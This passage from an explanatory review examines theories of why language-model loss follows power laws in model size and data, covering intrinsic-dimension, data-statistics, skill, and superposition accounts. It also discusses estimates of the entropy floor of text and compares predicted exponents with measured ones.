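None of this deals with transformers in particular. Havrilla and Liao supplied a proof for them. They assume that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold and that the values of the target function at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance raised to a power b, where b is at most 1. The Lipschitz case is b = 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the squared error of a transformer with N parameters and D training examples is then

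N^(−2/d) + N/D

The term N^(−2/d) is the error of a model too small to follow the function. The term N/D is the error from estimating too many parameters from too few examples. With plentiful data, only the first term matters, so the exponent for model size is 2/d. With limited data, the best model size makes the two terms equal, which gives N = D^(d/(d+2)). Substituting this into the bound gives an exponent for data of 2/(2+d). For general b, the exponents are 2b/d for model size and 2b/(2b+d) for data.

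The exponent for size is half of Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d because the assumptions here are weaker. A Lipschitz function may have a kink at every scale, in which case a sloping plane fits a small cell no better than a constant does. Step 2 of the derivation above therefore uses a constant for each cell. Sharma and Kaplan's exponent requires a smoother function. Nobody has measured how smooth next-token prediction is, so researchers can assume either exponent, and the two differ by a factor of two.

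The theorem is rigorous, but the transformer in it is not much like a real one. It uses only five numbers per token and gains accuracy by adding attention heads and extra tokens, and the proof assumes that training finds the best possible fit. The theorem also applies only to squared error, and cross-entropy is left to future work. Like the theorems of Bahri and colleagues, it assumes that each training example gives the true value of the function. In text, each context is followed by just one token drawn from the true probabilities, so a language model has to pool many similar contexts to estimate them.

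### Predicted and observed exponents

Havrilla and Liao then tested the formulas on language models with 125 million parameters. They trained the models on web pages from OpenWebText, SQL database code, and simple synthetic stories from TinyStories. They varied the amount of data over three orders of magnitude, fitted the exponent for data, and compared it with 2/(2+d), estimating the dimension d from the final-layer vectors of a trained model.

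The observed exponents all lay between 0.10 and 0.15. TinyStories had the largest, followed by SQL and OpenWebText. The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the observed values, mostly too high, and were correctly highest for TinyStories. For OpenWebText, the estimated dimension of about 15.6 gives a predicted exponent of 0.114.

This is the best direct evidence that the dimension of text affects the rate of improvement, though it is less precise than it looks. The observed values span only 0.05, so an error of 0.02 is a large part of the differences the theory is supposed to explain. Any dimension from about 12 to 18 would predict an exponent within 0.02 of 0.12. The match also depends on choosing b = 1. With b = 2, which the theorem doesn't cover, the same formula would predict 0.20 for OpenWebText, which is too high. Three collections are also too few to rule out the influence of some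 other property of the text that varies with dimension. Cagnetta and colleagues, for instance, predict the exponents of small language models from word statistics alone.

The predictions for model size were less accurate. Havrilla and Liao report that they were too low, but for GPT-2 the prediction seems too high, since a dimension of 15.6 gives 2/d = 0.129 and the observed exponent is 0.076. To explain the error, they suggest that the largest models were undertrained and that text has entropy of its own, but both would make the observed exponent smaller than the predicted one.

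A simpler check doesn't require measuring the dimension. In the theorem, the exponents for data and size both depend on d and b, and each determines the other. The data exponent should equal the size exponent divided by one plus the size exponent. Havrilla and Liao applied this check to published fits.

| Models | Observed exponent for size | Predicted exponent for data | Observed exponent for data |
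|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-type models (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Both predictions are roughly right but somewhat low. According to the formula, the data exponent must be the smaller of the two. That is true of the Chinchilla fit but not of the earlier one.

### How the fit changes the dimension

A more serious difficulty is that the table's two exponents for model size differ by a factor of more than four, even though both rows describe transformers trained on large collections of text. If α = 4/d, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, and an exponent of 0.34 implies about 12. If α = 2/d, the dimensions are about 26 and 6.

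Much of this gap probably arises because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a loss floor, while Kaplan and colleagues fitted one without. The hypothetical loss curve from the first section shows how much this can matter. It has a floor of 2 nats and a true exponent of 0.3, and it falls from 2.8 to 2.05 nats over four tenfold increases in scale. A power law with no floor, drawn through the same two endpoints, has an exponent of only 0.034. The 4/d formula gives a dimension of about 13 from the true exponent and about 118 from the exponent without a floor, although the data and the models are the same.

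The theory is about excess loss, so the fit with a floor is the appropriate one, even if its exact constants are in dispute. At an exponent of 0.34, halving the part of the loss that depends on model size takes about eight times as many parameters. The figure of 9,000 times is for halving the entire loss, including whatever part no model can remove, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

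Whether the theory is consistent with the measurements depends on which estimates of the dimension and the exponent one uses. Havrilla and Liao's measured dimensions of roughly 13 to 20 imply, by the 4/d rule, that α should be at least 0.20 to 0.31. The exponent of 0.34 meets that condition, but 0.076 does not. With a dimension of 90 or more, both exponents comfortably satisfy the rule. The geometric theory of language will remain plausible but only loosely tested until researchers agree on the dimension of text and measure it for the same models and data from which they take an exponent with a proper floor.

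### What would end the power law

Sharma and Kaplan give several reasons why improvement with model size must eventually stop or change. If the dataset is finite, larger models eventually begin to overfit it. If the data contain any entropy, the loss levels off at that entropy even with unlimited examples. Both would happen whatever the shape of the surface the data lie on.

Their remaining reason is geometric. The surface may be shaped like a pancake, with thin directions that only very large models can resolve. Suppose it is one unit long in ten directions and a hundredth of a unit thick in a few others. In the cube-cutting argument, dividing the thin directions doesn't help until the cells are about 0.01 units on a side, and by then there are 10^20 of them. The loss might stall around this point and then start to fall again, but more slowly, because the thin directions would now add to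 the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan offer no evidence that text has such a shape.

The theory also predicts that the range of model sizes over which the power law holds should grow exponentially with d. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, and it is reasonable to expect performance to change smoothly as the cells shrink by that much. For language models, the law has held over at least five orders of magnitude. If the dimension is 53, a model 100,000 times larger than another has a resolution only about 25% finer, so even five orders of magnitude would be a small part of the predicted range. If the dimension is 12, the resolution would be about 2.6 times finer.

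Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction with their artificial teachers. These produce no entropy, so the researchers substituted an arbitrary loss of 0.006 and looked at how large a student had to be to reach it. Each extra dimension multiplied the required size by about 1.6 with cross-entropy loss and by about 2.3 with squared error. For the simplest teachers they had to extrapolate, because even their smallest students already had a loss below 0.006. The result adds little independent support, because an exponent of 4/d more or less implies that the size needed to reach a fixed loss grows exponentially with d.

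This theory therefore gives only limited support to the idea that scaling will flatten early because language is low-dimensional. A low dimension would let smaller models get close to the floor, but only because each increase in size would remove more of the excess loss. With a high dimension, each gain would take a larger increase in size, so the gains would be spread over a vast range of sizes. Neither a low nor a high dimension would make the loss stop falling while it is still well above the floor.

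## Do the statistics of text, or the model, set the rate of improvement?

The exponent 4/d depends on the dimension of a surface, which researchers cannot yet measure reliably for text. Cagnetta and colleagues instead derive an exponent from the entropy of the next token and the correlations between tokens.

### How far back a model can learn to look

The theory covers models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the number of training tokens, D, limits their performance. A word can affect the choice of another word a hundred tokens later, but the effect is weak and hard to distinguish from chance in a small corpus. The amount of preceding text a model can usefully draw on therefore depends on D.

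1. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. As n grows, H_n falls towards a limit, H_∞. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap shrinks as a power of the context length, so that H_n − H_∞ is proportional to n^(−γ).
2. For every pair of tokens, take the probability that one follows the other n positions later, and subtract the probability expected if they were independent. The strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value) measures correlation at distance n. The theory assumes that it fades as n^(−β). This β has nothing to do with the data exponent β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.
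3. An estimate of the table from D tokens has random errors proportional to 1/√D. A correlation stands out only if it is larger than these errors, which requires D to be at least proportional to n^(2β). So D tokens reveal correlations up to a horizon proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
4. Suppose a model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within the horizon, and gets nothing from those beyond it. Its loss is then close to the entropy H_n at the horizon. Putting the horizon in place of n in step 1 gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

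The third step is like detecting a biased coin. After 10,000 tosses, the random error in the share of heads is about half a percentage point, so a bias of two points is easy to detect, but a bias of a tenth of a point is too small to detect. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many tosses.

The exponent γ/(2β) is large when extra context is very informative and when correlations fade slowly, because distant tokens then become usable early.

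### Measurements on two collections of text

Because most long contexts are too rare to count, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated H_n by training models on increasingly large samples and recording the loss at each context length. For short contexts, the loss converged to a limiting curve, which they took as the entropy. Transformers of several designs gave the same curve as Mamba, a state-space model without attention, and infini-gram, a method based on counting matching passages. This is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained β directly by counting pairs of tokens.

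They did this for TinyStories and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then compared the predicted exponents with the learning curves of GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
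| Observed, first five points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all points used | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Growth of the horizon with ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Excess loss removed by ten times the data | 35% | 28% |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | About 42 times as much | About 140 times as much |

The predictions match the observations without being fitted to the learning curves. For TinyStories, the observed exponent gradually falls as the fit includes larger samples. The theory predicts some slowing of this kind once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

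A more detailed test compares the loss curves for each context length. If the theory is right, these curves should have the same shape once the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. For both collections, the rescaled curves nearly coincided, and the match got visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its margin of error. The exception was the Llama-style model, whose curves matched best at a β of about 0.65, although its overall exponent was still compatible with the prediction.

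Cagnetta and colleagues also checked the assumption in step 4. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they used only samples at least ten times larger than the size at which those contexts become usable. In that range, the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted overall rate, so slow learning within the horizon does not seem to be what limits the models.

The agreement is less certain for WikiText than for TinyStories. For WikiText, the central value of γ comes from only three context lengths, and β comes from six distances of up to 32 tokens. Beyond 32 tokens, the correlations follow a different slope.

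The fits for γ and for the overall learning curves also appear to omit a loss floor, which amounts to treating H_∞ as negligible. The omission should flatten both curves in much the same way, because the theory equates the loss with the entropy at the horizon, so the match is still evidence for the horizon. But if the floor is substantial, the true exponents for excess loss are larger than 0.185 and 0.141, and ten times the data would remove more than 35% and 28% of the excess loss, respectively.

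### A limit on what a given amount of text can teach

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the dataset alone set a fundamental limit on language model performance. The limit applies to a given amount of data. If even the strongest correlation at some distance cannot be distinguished from noise, it seems unlikely that a model could learn the structure at that distance. With more data from the same source, the correlation becomes detectable and the limit moves.

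Cagnetta and colleagues point out that even in this form the limit may not hold for every architecture. On toy data built from a simple hierarchy, transformers behave as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks do better. A convolutional network applies the same detectors at every position, which suits data whose rules are the same everywhere. Nobody has shown that natural language has structure that an architecture could exploit in a similar way, but Cagnetta and colleagues think some undiscovered class of architectures might learn from text with a larger exponent.

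An architecture can also improve more slowly than γ/(2β), the rate set by the statistics of the text. The full theory has another exponent, δ, for how fast a model learns to use the tokens within its horizon, and the loss falls at the slower of the two rates. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and models based on counting to have a small δ, because the number of possible contexts grows rapidly with context length. So the statistics of the text determine the exponent only for architectures that learn quickly within the horizon, as the tested transformers seem to do.

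All of these tests were small. The longest horizons were a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of over 100,000. With WikiText's β, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about four million times as much text. This figure is only illustrative, because the correlations in WikiText already change slope at 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the horizon is still what limits models at industrial scale.

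### Rare skills and long tails

Other theories attribute the scaling law to a long tail of patterns in the data that are individually rare but collectively important. Brill (2024) reviews several of these theories in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* and offers an explanation for the tail.

Michaud and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that prediction consists of many separate skills, which models learn in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. A model with room for N skills learns the N most common ones. Its remaining loss is the total frequency of the rest, which is proportional to N^(−(a−1)). If a is 2, learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to a tenth.

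Limited data have a similar effect, because a model cannot learn a skill that never appears in its training examples. A skill is likely to appear in D examples only if its frequency is at least about 1/D, so the examples cover roughly the D^(1/a) most common skills. The remaining loss is proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a). If a is 2, ten times as much data reduces that loss to about a third.

If the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data is α/(1 + α). Havrilla and Liao derived the same relation from the geometry of a smooth surface and found that it roughly fits published scaling laws. Because a long list of separate skills also predicts this relation, the rough fit cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

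*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) replaces the list of skills with a spectrum, which records how much the data vary along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. If the i-th amount is proportional to i^(−a), a model that captures the m largest misses a remainder proportional to m^(−(a−1)), by the same sum as for skills. The paper derives the resulting scaling laws for a model with randomly chosen features. Cagnetta and colleagues doubt that theories with fixed features can explain much about language models, which learn their features during training.

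All these theories assume a power law in the data, and Brill tries to explain where it comes from. He uses percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed links join into clusters. He pictures the possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right output for both. A cluster of linked points is then a skill.

The sizes of the clusters depend on the share of neighbours that are linked. At a critical share, there are clusters of all sizes, and the k-th largest has a size proportional to 1/k². Above it, a single giant cluster contains most of the linked points, and the task becomes learning a function on one surface, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Below it, all clusters are finite, and very large ones become rare. The skill theory and the surface theory would then describe different kinds of data. A model might still have to learn a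 surface within each skill, because at the critical share each large cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4.

Brill argues that useful datasets are probably near the critical share. Far fewer links would leave little to generalise from, and far more would make the task too hard to learn efficiently. The 1/k² size law gives a = 2, so he predicts a data exponent of 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, and the replication attempt found 0.37. Brill concludes that language models could probably learn somewhat more efficiently from data than they do now.

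So far he has tested the theory only on simulated clusters, using a simple method that predicts each point from its nearest neighbour. The results matched the predicted exponents for model size and data. But nobody has found such clusters in text, and the prediction of 0.5 depends on them.

### Scaling laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws need a power law in the data. They generated a graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of sharing an edge. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk that chose each neighbouring node with equal probability. No node appeared much more often than the others, and correlations faded exponentially with distance instead of as a power law.

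The loss nevertheless followed a power law plus a constant. The average exponent was 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential fit had about seven times the squared error for model size and 24 times for data. A smaller graph of 1,000 nodes gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68.

These results refute the idea that every scaling law reflects a power law in the data. They do not contradict the horizon theory, which is about tokens that depend on a long context. In a random walk, the next step depends only on the current node, so a longer horizon doesn't help, and the models improve only by learning the probabilities of the next steps more accurately.

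Two learners can also be compared on the same random walks. With enough data, a program that counts how often each node follows each other node has an excess loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent is 0.75, so their excess loss falls more slowly as data is added. On real text, where contexts are long, the transformer would probably learn faster than a counting program.

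Barkeshli and colleagues then simplified real language step by step. They trained small transformers with one or two layers on educational web pages and used them to generate text. They also generated text from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. They then trained the same type of two-layer transformer on each kind of text.

| Training text | Approximate loss floor | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
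|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size nearly doubles between real text and bigram text with the same learner, so the data clearly affect it. The exponent for data changes much less, by not much more than the spread between individual fits (about 0.05 to 0.09). Text from a four-layer transformer gave almost the same results as text from a two-layer one. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a two-layer learner cannot capture the difference between the two, which would mean that the learner's size limits how much the text can influence the result.

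In the table, bigram text has the highest floor because so little of it is predictable, yet models approach its floor fastest as they grow. The claims about the floor and the rate of improvement therefore need separate treatment.

Barkeshli and colleagues also found different exponents for the same source of text. Two-layer transformers set up in the standard way had exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.51 for data. When the initial parameters and learning rates were adjusted to the network's width, the exponents were 0.50 and 0.41. The context length and the number of examples per training step also differed, so the change may not be due to the setup alone, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They add that small models often fall short because training fails to find a good solution that exists. If so, tuning the training method separately for each size could change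 the exponent a great deal, or even remove the power law.

### How a model's width could set the rate

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derive a scaling law mostly from the model itself. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors that are at most a few thousand numbers long. It can do this through superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

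Liu and colleagues studied superposition in a toy network trained to compress a long list of features, most of them zero at any time, into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. They controlled how many features the network stored by changing a training setting.

With weak superposition, the model stored roughly the m most common features cleanly and dropped the rest. The loss was the total frequency of the dropped features. As in the skill theory, it followed a power law only if the frequencies did, with an exponent of a − 1.

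With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in *m* dimensions add up to one, so its average squared overlap with the axes is 1/*m*. When a network packs many directions as evenly as it can, their squared overlaps are also about 1/*m*, so the loss halves each time the width doubles. Liu and colleagues found this whether feature frequencies fell linearly, exponentially or as a power law. The loss fell faster with width only when the frequencies were very skewed, with *a* above about 1.5.

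Real language models seem to have strong superposition. In four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps between the output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m. After allowing for loss unrelated to size, the models' loss fell as width to the power −0.91. For token frequencies, a is close to 1, well within the range where the toy network's exponent is 1.

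In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about the 2.5th power of the width m, so a loss proportional to 1/m implies an α of about 0.40. This is fairly close to the fitted value of about 0.35. But Brill's theory fits equally well if the number of patterns a model can store grows in proportion to its width, which implies an α of 0.39. We therefore cannot tell from the published exponent whether the rate comes from clusters in the data or from crowding in the model.

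The results on simplified language are also hard to explain with the superposition theory. The same architecture had an exponent for model size of 0.98 on bigram text and 0.50 on real text, which should not happen if crowding alone sets the exponent. Liu and colleagues allow for a second source of loss in the layers that process the context, and real text may need more of that processing than bigram text does. They have no formula for this second loss and assume that it shrinks at a similar rate.

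Their theory does not cover scaling with data either. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to progress during training and finds that, without superposition, the exponents depend partly on the statistics of the input data.

Liu and colleagues think scaling by width is reaching its limits because it is inefficient. At the Chinchilla proportions, halving the loss from crowding takes nearly six times as many parameters. They expect the largest models to gain more from extra layers, which may follow a different law. In their account, the network's design causes this slowdown, which would occur however rich the text was.

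### Changing the text and the model separately

The most direct way to settle the question is to change the text and the architecture one at a time. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on the Line*, using over 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training). They studied loss-to-loss scaling, the relation between a model's loss on one collection of text and its loss on another collection or on a set of test questions.

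Changing the training text shifted these curves substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design, hardly shifted them. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost none. The table shows the average loss on the correct answers to several sets of test questions, for models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens.

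| Training text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching architecture changes the loss by at most 0.16. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to either of the other collections raises it by 0.64 to 0.87.

This is strong evidence that the text determines what a model gets better at as its training loss falls, but not that the text alone determines how fast the loss falls. A loss-to-loss curve does not show how much computation a model needs to reach each point, so two models can follow the same curve even if one needs ten times as much computation as the other. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that the laws relating computation to loss depend on architecture and optimisation as well as on data. They therefore advise developers to choose the text for the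 abilities they want and the architecture for efficiency.

Even the finding about routes may have exceptions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a training method that gradually adds layers to a model and changes how its loss translates into accuracy on tests. Some models trained by other researchers also deviated notably from the curves of the models the group trained itself, possibly because the deviating models use the same vectors for input and output tokens.

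The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim about the rate, that the data strongly influence the exponent but do not fix it for every model. Text statistics predicted the data exponents of small transformers well, but the exponent for model size depends on both the text and the network. Data exponents can also differ on the same text. On TinyStories, Havrilla and Liao observed a data exponent of at most 0.15, while most of Cagnetta and colleagues' fits gave higher values. The two groups used different models and training procedures. A stronger test would be to train several architectures on several text collections, fit every exponent with a loss floor, and measure how much of the variation in exponents comes from the text.

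Because the data strongly influence the rate of improvement, developers can also raise that rate by choosing better training text. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which Cagnetta and colleagues cite, Sorscher and colleagues showed in theory and in practice that selecting which examples to train on can produce faster than power-law improvement. Brill limits his predictions to uniform random sampling, and suggests that training on fewer examples of common patterns and more of rare ones could produce faster improvement than he predicts. An exponent measured on randomly sampled text therefore does not limit how fast a model can learn from better-selected text.

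## Is there a floor under the loss, and how close are models to it?

A developer can use a scaling exponent to calculate what share of the excess loss (the loss above the floor) the next tenfold increase in data or parameters will remove. The reduction in nats also depends on how much excess loss remains, and therefore on where the floor is.

The floor under the loss for a context of n tokens is the conditional entropy of the next token, H_n, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several possible tokens will come next. H_n falls towards a limit as the context grows, and that limit could be zero.

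H_n is hard to determine. A model's average loss on new text is an upper bound. A lower bound would require a proof that no predictor could do better, and nobody knows how to prove that for natural text. Text that looks random may follow a rule that no one has noticed. A long run of digits from the middle of pi looks random to most readers, but it has almost no entropy for a predictor that recognises the number and can compute it. Researchers therefore estimate H_n by measuring how well people or models predict text, or by extrapolating from models of different sizes.

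### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English by asking a person to guess a text one character at a time. The person saw the preceding characters and kept guessing until the answer was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He used 27 symbols, the letters and the space, so a text with no pattern would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character.

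The list of numbers gives an upper bound on the entropy. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could reconstruct the text from the list, so the text cannot carry more information than the list does. Shannon also derived a lower bound, which assumes that the subject guesses characters in order from most to least probable. If the subject needs one guess 80% of the time, two guesses 10% and three guesses 10%, the entropy lies between 0.48 and 0.92 bits per character. The bounds differ because the numbers show how the subject ranked the possible characters, but not how probable the subject thought each one was.

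With 100 preceding characters, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

### How far the entropy falls with context

Shannon thought that the entropy had nearly levelled off by 100 characters of context. In 1990 W. Hilberg argued that the same data fit a decline proportional to 1/√n, where n is the length of the context. Quadrupling the context would then halve the entropy, and the limit would be zero. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) used language models to estimate the entropy at contexts about a hundred times longer than Shannon could.

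They ran four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 30,000 long web pages from C4. At each position they recorded the loss on the next token given everything before it, then averaged the losses for each context length. They converted the lengths from tokens to characters because the models use different tokenisers.

With 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no plateau for any model. This is consistent with Hilberg's limit of zero, but the decline was much slower than the data for short contexts would suggest. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models had almost identical losses. The fourth, which Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves on at least a hundred times less data, had a higher loss that declined slightly more slowly.

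They also looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting pairs of characters a fixed distance apart and calculating how much knowing one helps predict the other. In C4, this mutual information was tiny but measurable at distances of thousands of characters, and it fell slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.12. In Wikipedia articles, it was smaller and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

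Poems, by contrast, had much higher losses than web pages or encyclopedia articles, and those losses seemed to reach a real plateau. Scheibner and colleagues cannot tell whether this is a property of poetry or whether the models had seen too little of it in training.

All of these curves are upper bounds, and they are probably loosest at long contexts. During training, the loss at short contexts quickly approached its final value, while the loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. Better models might therefore show a steeper decline in loss as context grows. But C4 is an old public collection, and a model that had memorised some of the test pages would have a misleadingly low loss on them.

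A model's own uncertainty doesn't show where the floor is either. In three of the four models, the average entropy of the predictions at long contexts closely matched the actual loss. Perfect predictions would produce this match, but so would well-calibrated predictions that ignore useful information in the context. In the weather diary from the first section, a model that always gives "sun" a probability of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is 0.24 bits higher than a model could achieve by using yesterday's entry.

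### An estimate from the structure of stories

If a theory could derive the entropy of text from its structure, the estimate would not depend on how good current models are. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) represents a story as a tree in which the whole text splits into at most K chunks, each chunk splits into at most K smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens.

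In the simplest version of the theory, a program splits each chunk by placing K − 1 dividers at random among its tokens, with every arrangement equally likely. If K is 4, a chunk of ten tokens can split in 286 ways. The entropy of the whole tree is the logarithm of the number of possible first splits, plus the average entropy of the smaller trees below. For long texts, this entropy grows in proportion to the number of tokens, at about 2.5 nats per token when K is 4.

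Zhong and colleagues chose K by having language models divide real texts into meaningful chunks and comparing the chunk sizes with those of random trees. The best value was 2 for AI-written stories for small children, 3 for children's stories written by people, 4 for stories from Reddit and 6 for modern poetry. They then measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 of the Reddit stories. At three to four characters per token, this is about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, within Shannon's range.

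The closeness of the two figures does not establish a floor of 2.5 nats, because a tree of chunk sizes leaves out the words. If each text determines its tree, the entropy of the text is the entropy of the tree plus the entropy of the words once the tree is known. Taken literally, the result would leave at most 0.06 nats per token for all the word choices that the tree does not determine, which is hard to believe. More likely, real trees are more predictable than random trees with similar chunk sizes. For instance, Zhong and colleagues found that the meaningful chunks matched grammatical clauses far more often than random chunks did.

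### Extrapolating from many models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates a floor to calculate how much of the loss above it can be removed by an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. For educational web pages and a context of 512 bytes, the paper extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. (In English text, a byte is nearly always one character.) The best model measured under the same conditions, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. On these figures, its loss is 0.044 bits per byte above the floor, and this excess is 7% of its total loss.

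For two other collections, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, they fitted the floor to 28 groups of models from five families. They gave each family its own power laws but required all five to share one floor. The table gives the results in bits per byte.

| Text | Best estimate of the floor | Range from the fit | Lowest measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.593 | None given | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
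| Web pages collected in August 2026 | 0.458 | 0.375 to 0.508 | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |
| C4 web pages from 2019 | 0.556 | 0.461 to 0.613 | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) |

If the best estimates of the floor are right, better models could reduce the lowest measured losses by only 5–8%. If the floor is at the bottom of the fitted ranges, they could reduce them by more than a fifth. Each fitted range extends above the lowest measured loss, where the floor cannot be, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the ranges off at that loss. They name uncertainty about the floor as their most important limitation.

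Their experiments with small models show why a fit constrains the floor so weakly. They fitted a scaling law to 78 combinations of model size and training budget. The typical error of the fit was 0.0193 with the floor fixed at 0.593 bits per byte, 0.0200 with it fixed at 0.638, and 0.0191 with it left free. The models' losses are too far above both floors for the fit to distinguish between them. The largest model, with 170 million parameters, still had a loss of about 1.1 bits per byte after 8.5 billion bytes of training text.

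The ensembles measure some of the excess loss without an estimate of the floor, because any improvement over their members' average loss must have been excess. Three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting points and other chance details of training had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the recent pages. Combining their predictions lowered it to 0.435. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.334 on the same pages, so the three models had at least ten times as much excess loss as combining them removed. Similar models share most of their errors, which also weakens any inference from the close agreement among the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested.

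### Two floors from the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, estimates how much excess loss remains, but the estimate depends on the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted them in their 2024 replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling*. The table applies both sets of constants to a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Losses are in nats per token, and each entry is rounded separately.

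| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Excess from limited model size, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Excess from limited data, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total excess | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Excess after ten times the parameters and data | 0.124 | 0.069 |

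The two fits predict losses that differ by only 2%, but the original fit puts the loss over 50% further above its floor than the other does. Nearly all of the difference in this excess comes from the data term. With an exponent of 0.28, this term falls so slowly that it looks much like a constant over the range of the experiments. A fit can therefore attribute part of the same loss either to a shortage of data, which more text would reduce, or to the floor, which more text would not change.

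The disagreement grows with extrapolation. Suppose a developer increases parameters and data in equal proportion until the total excess is only 0.01 nats. This takes about 5 million times the original model's computation under the refit, and about 2.5 billion times under the original constants.

### Could the floor be close to zero?

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found an even larger disagreement when they changed the formula instead of the constants. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of program code, and measured the loss on a separate private codebase. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave a floor of 0.219 per token. A more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the data exponent changes with model size, gave a floor of about 0.0000008.

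Both formulas fit the runs well, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82%, but they imply very different amounts of room for improvement. The best of three larger test runs, a model with 2.27 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens, had a loss of 0.254. About 14% of that loss is above the floor if the floor is 0.219, but nearly all of it is if the floor is practically zero.

Farseer predicted all three test runs more accurately. The simpler formula's predicted losses were 1.7–3.5% too high, so its floor may well be too high as well. This does not show that the true floor is zero, because a somewhat lower positive floor could also explain the errors. Farseer may also predict better partly because it has nine adjustable constants, while the simpler formula has five. A much larger experiment could show which formula is more accurate. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on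 10 trillion tokens of code, the simpler formula predicts a loss of 0.23, while Farseer predicts about 0.17, which is below the simpler formula's floor.

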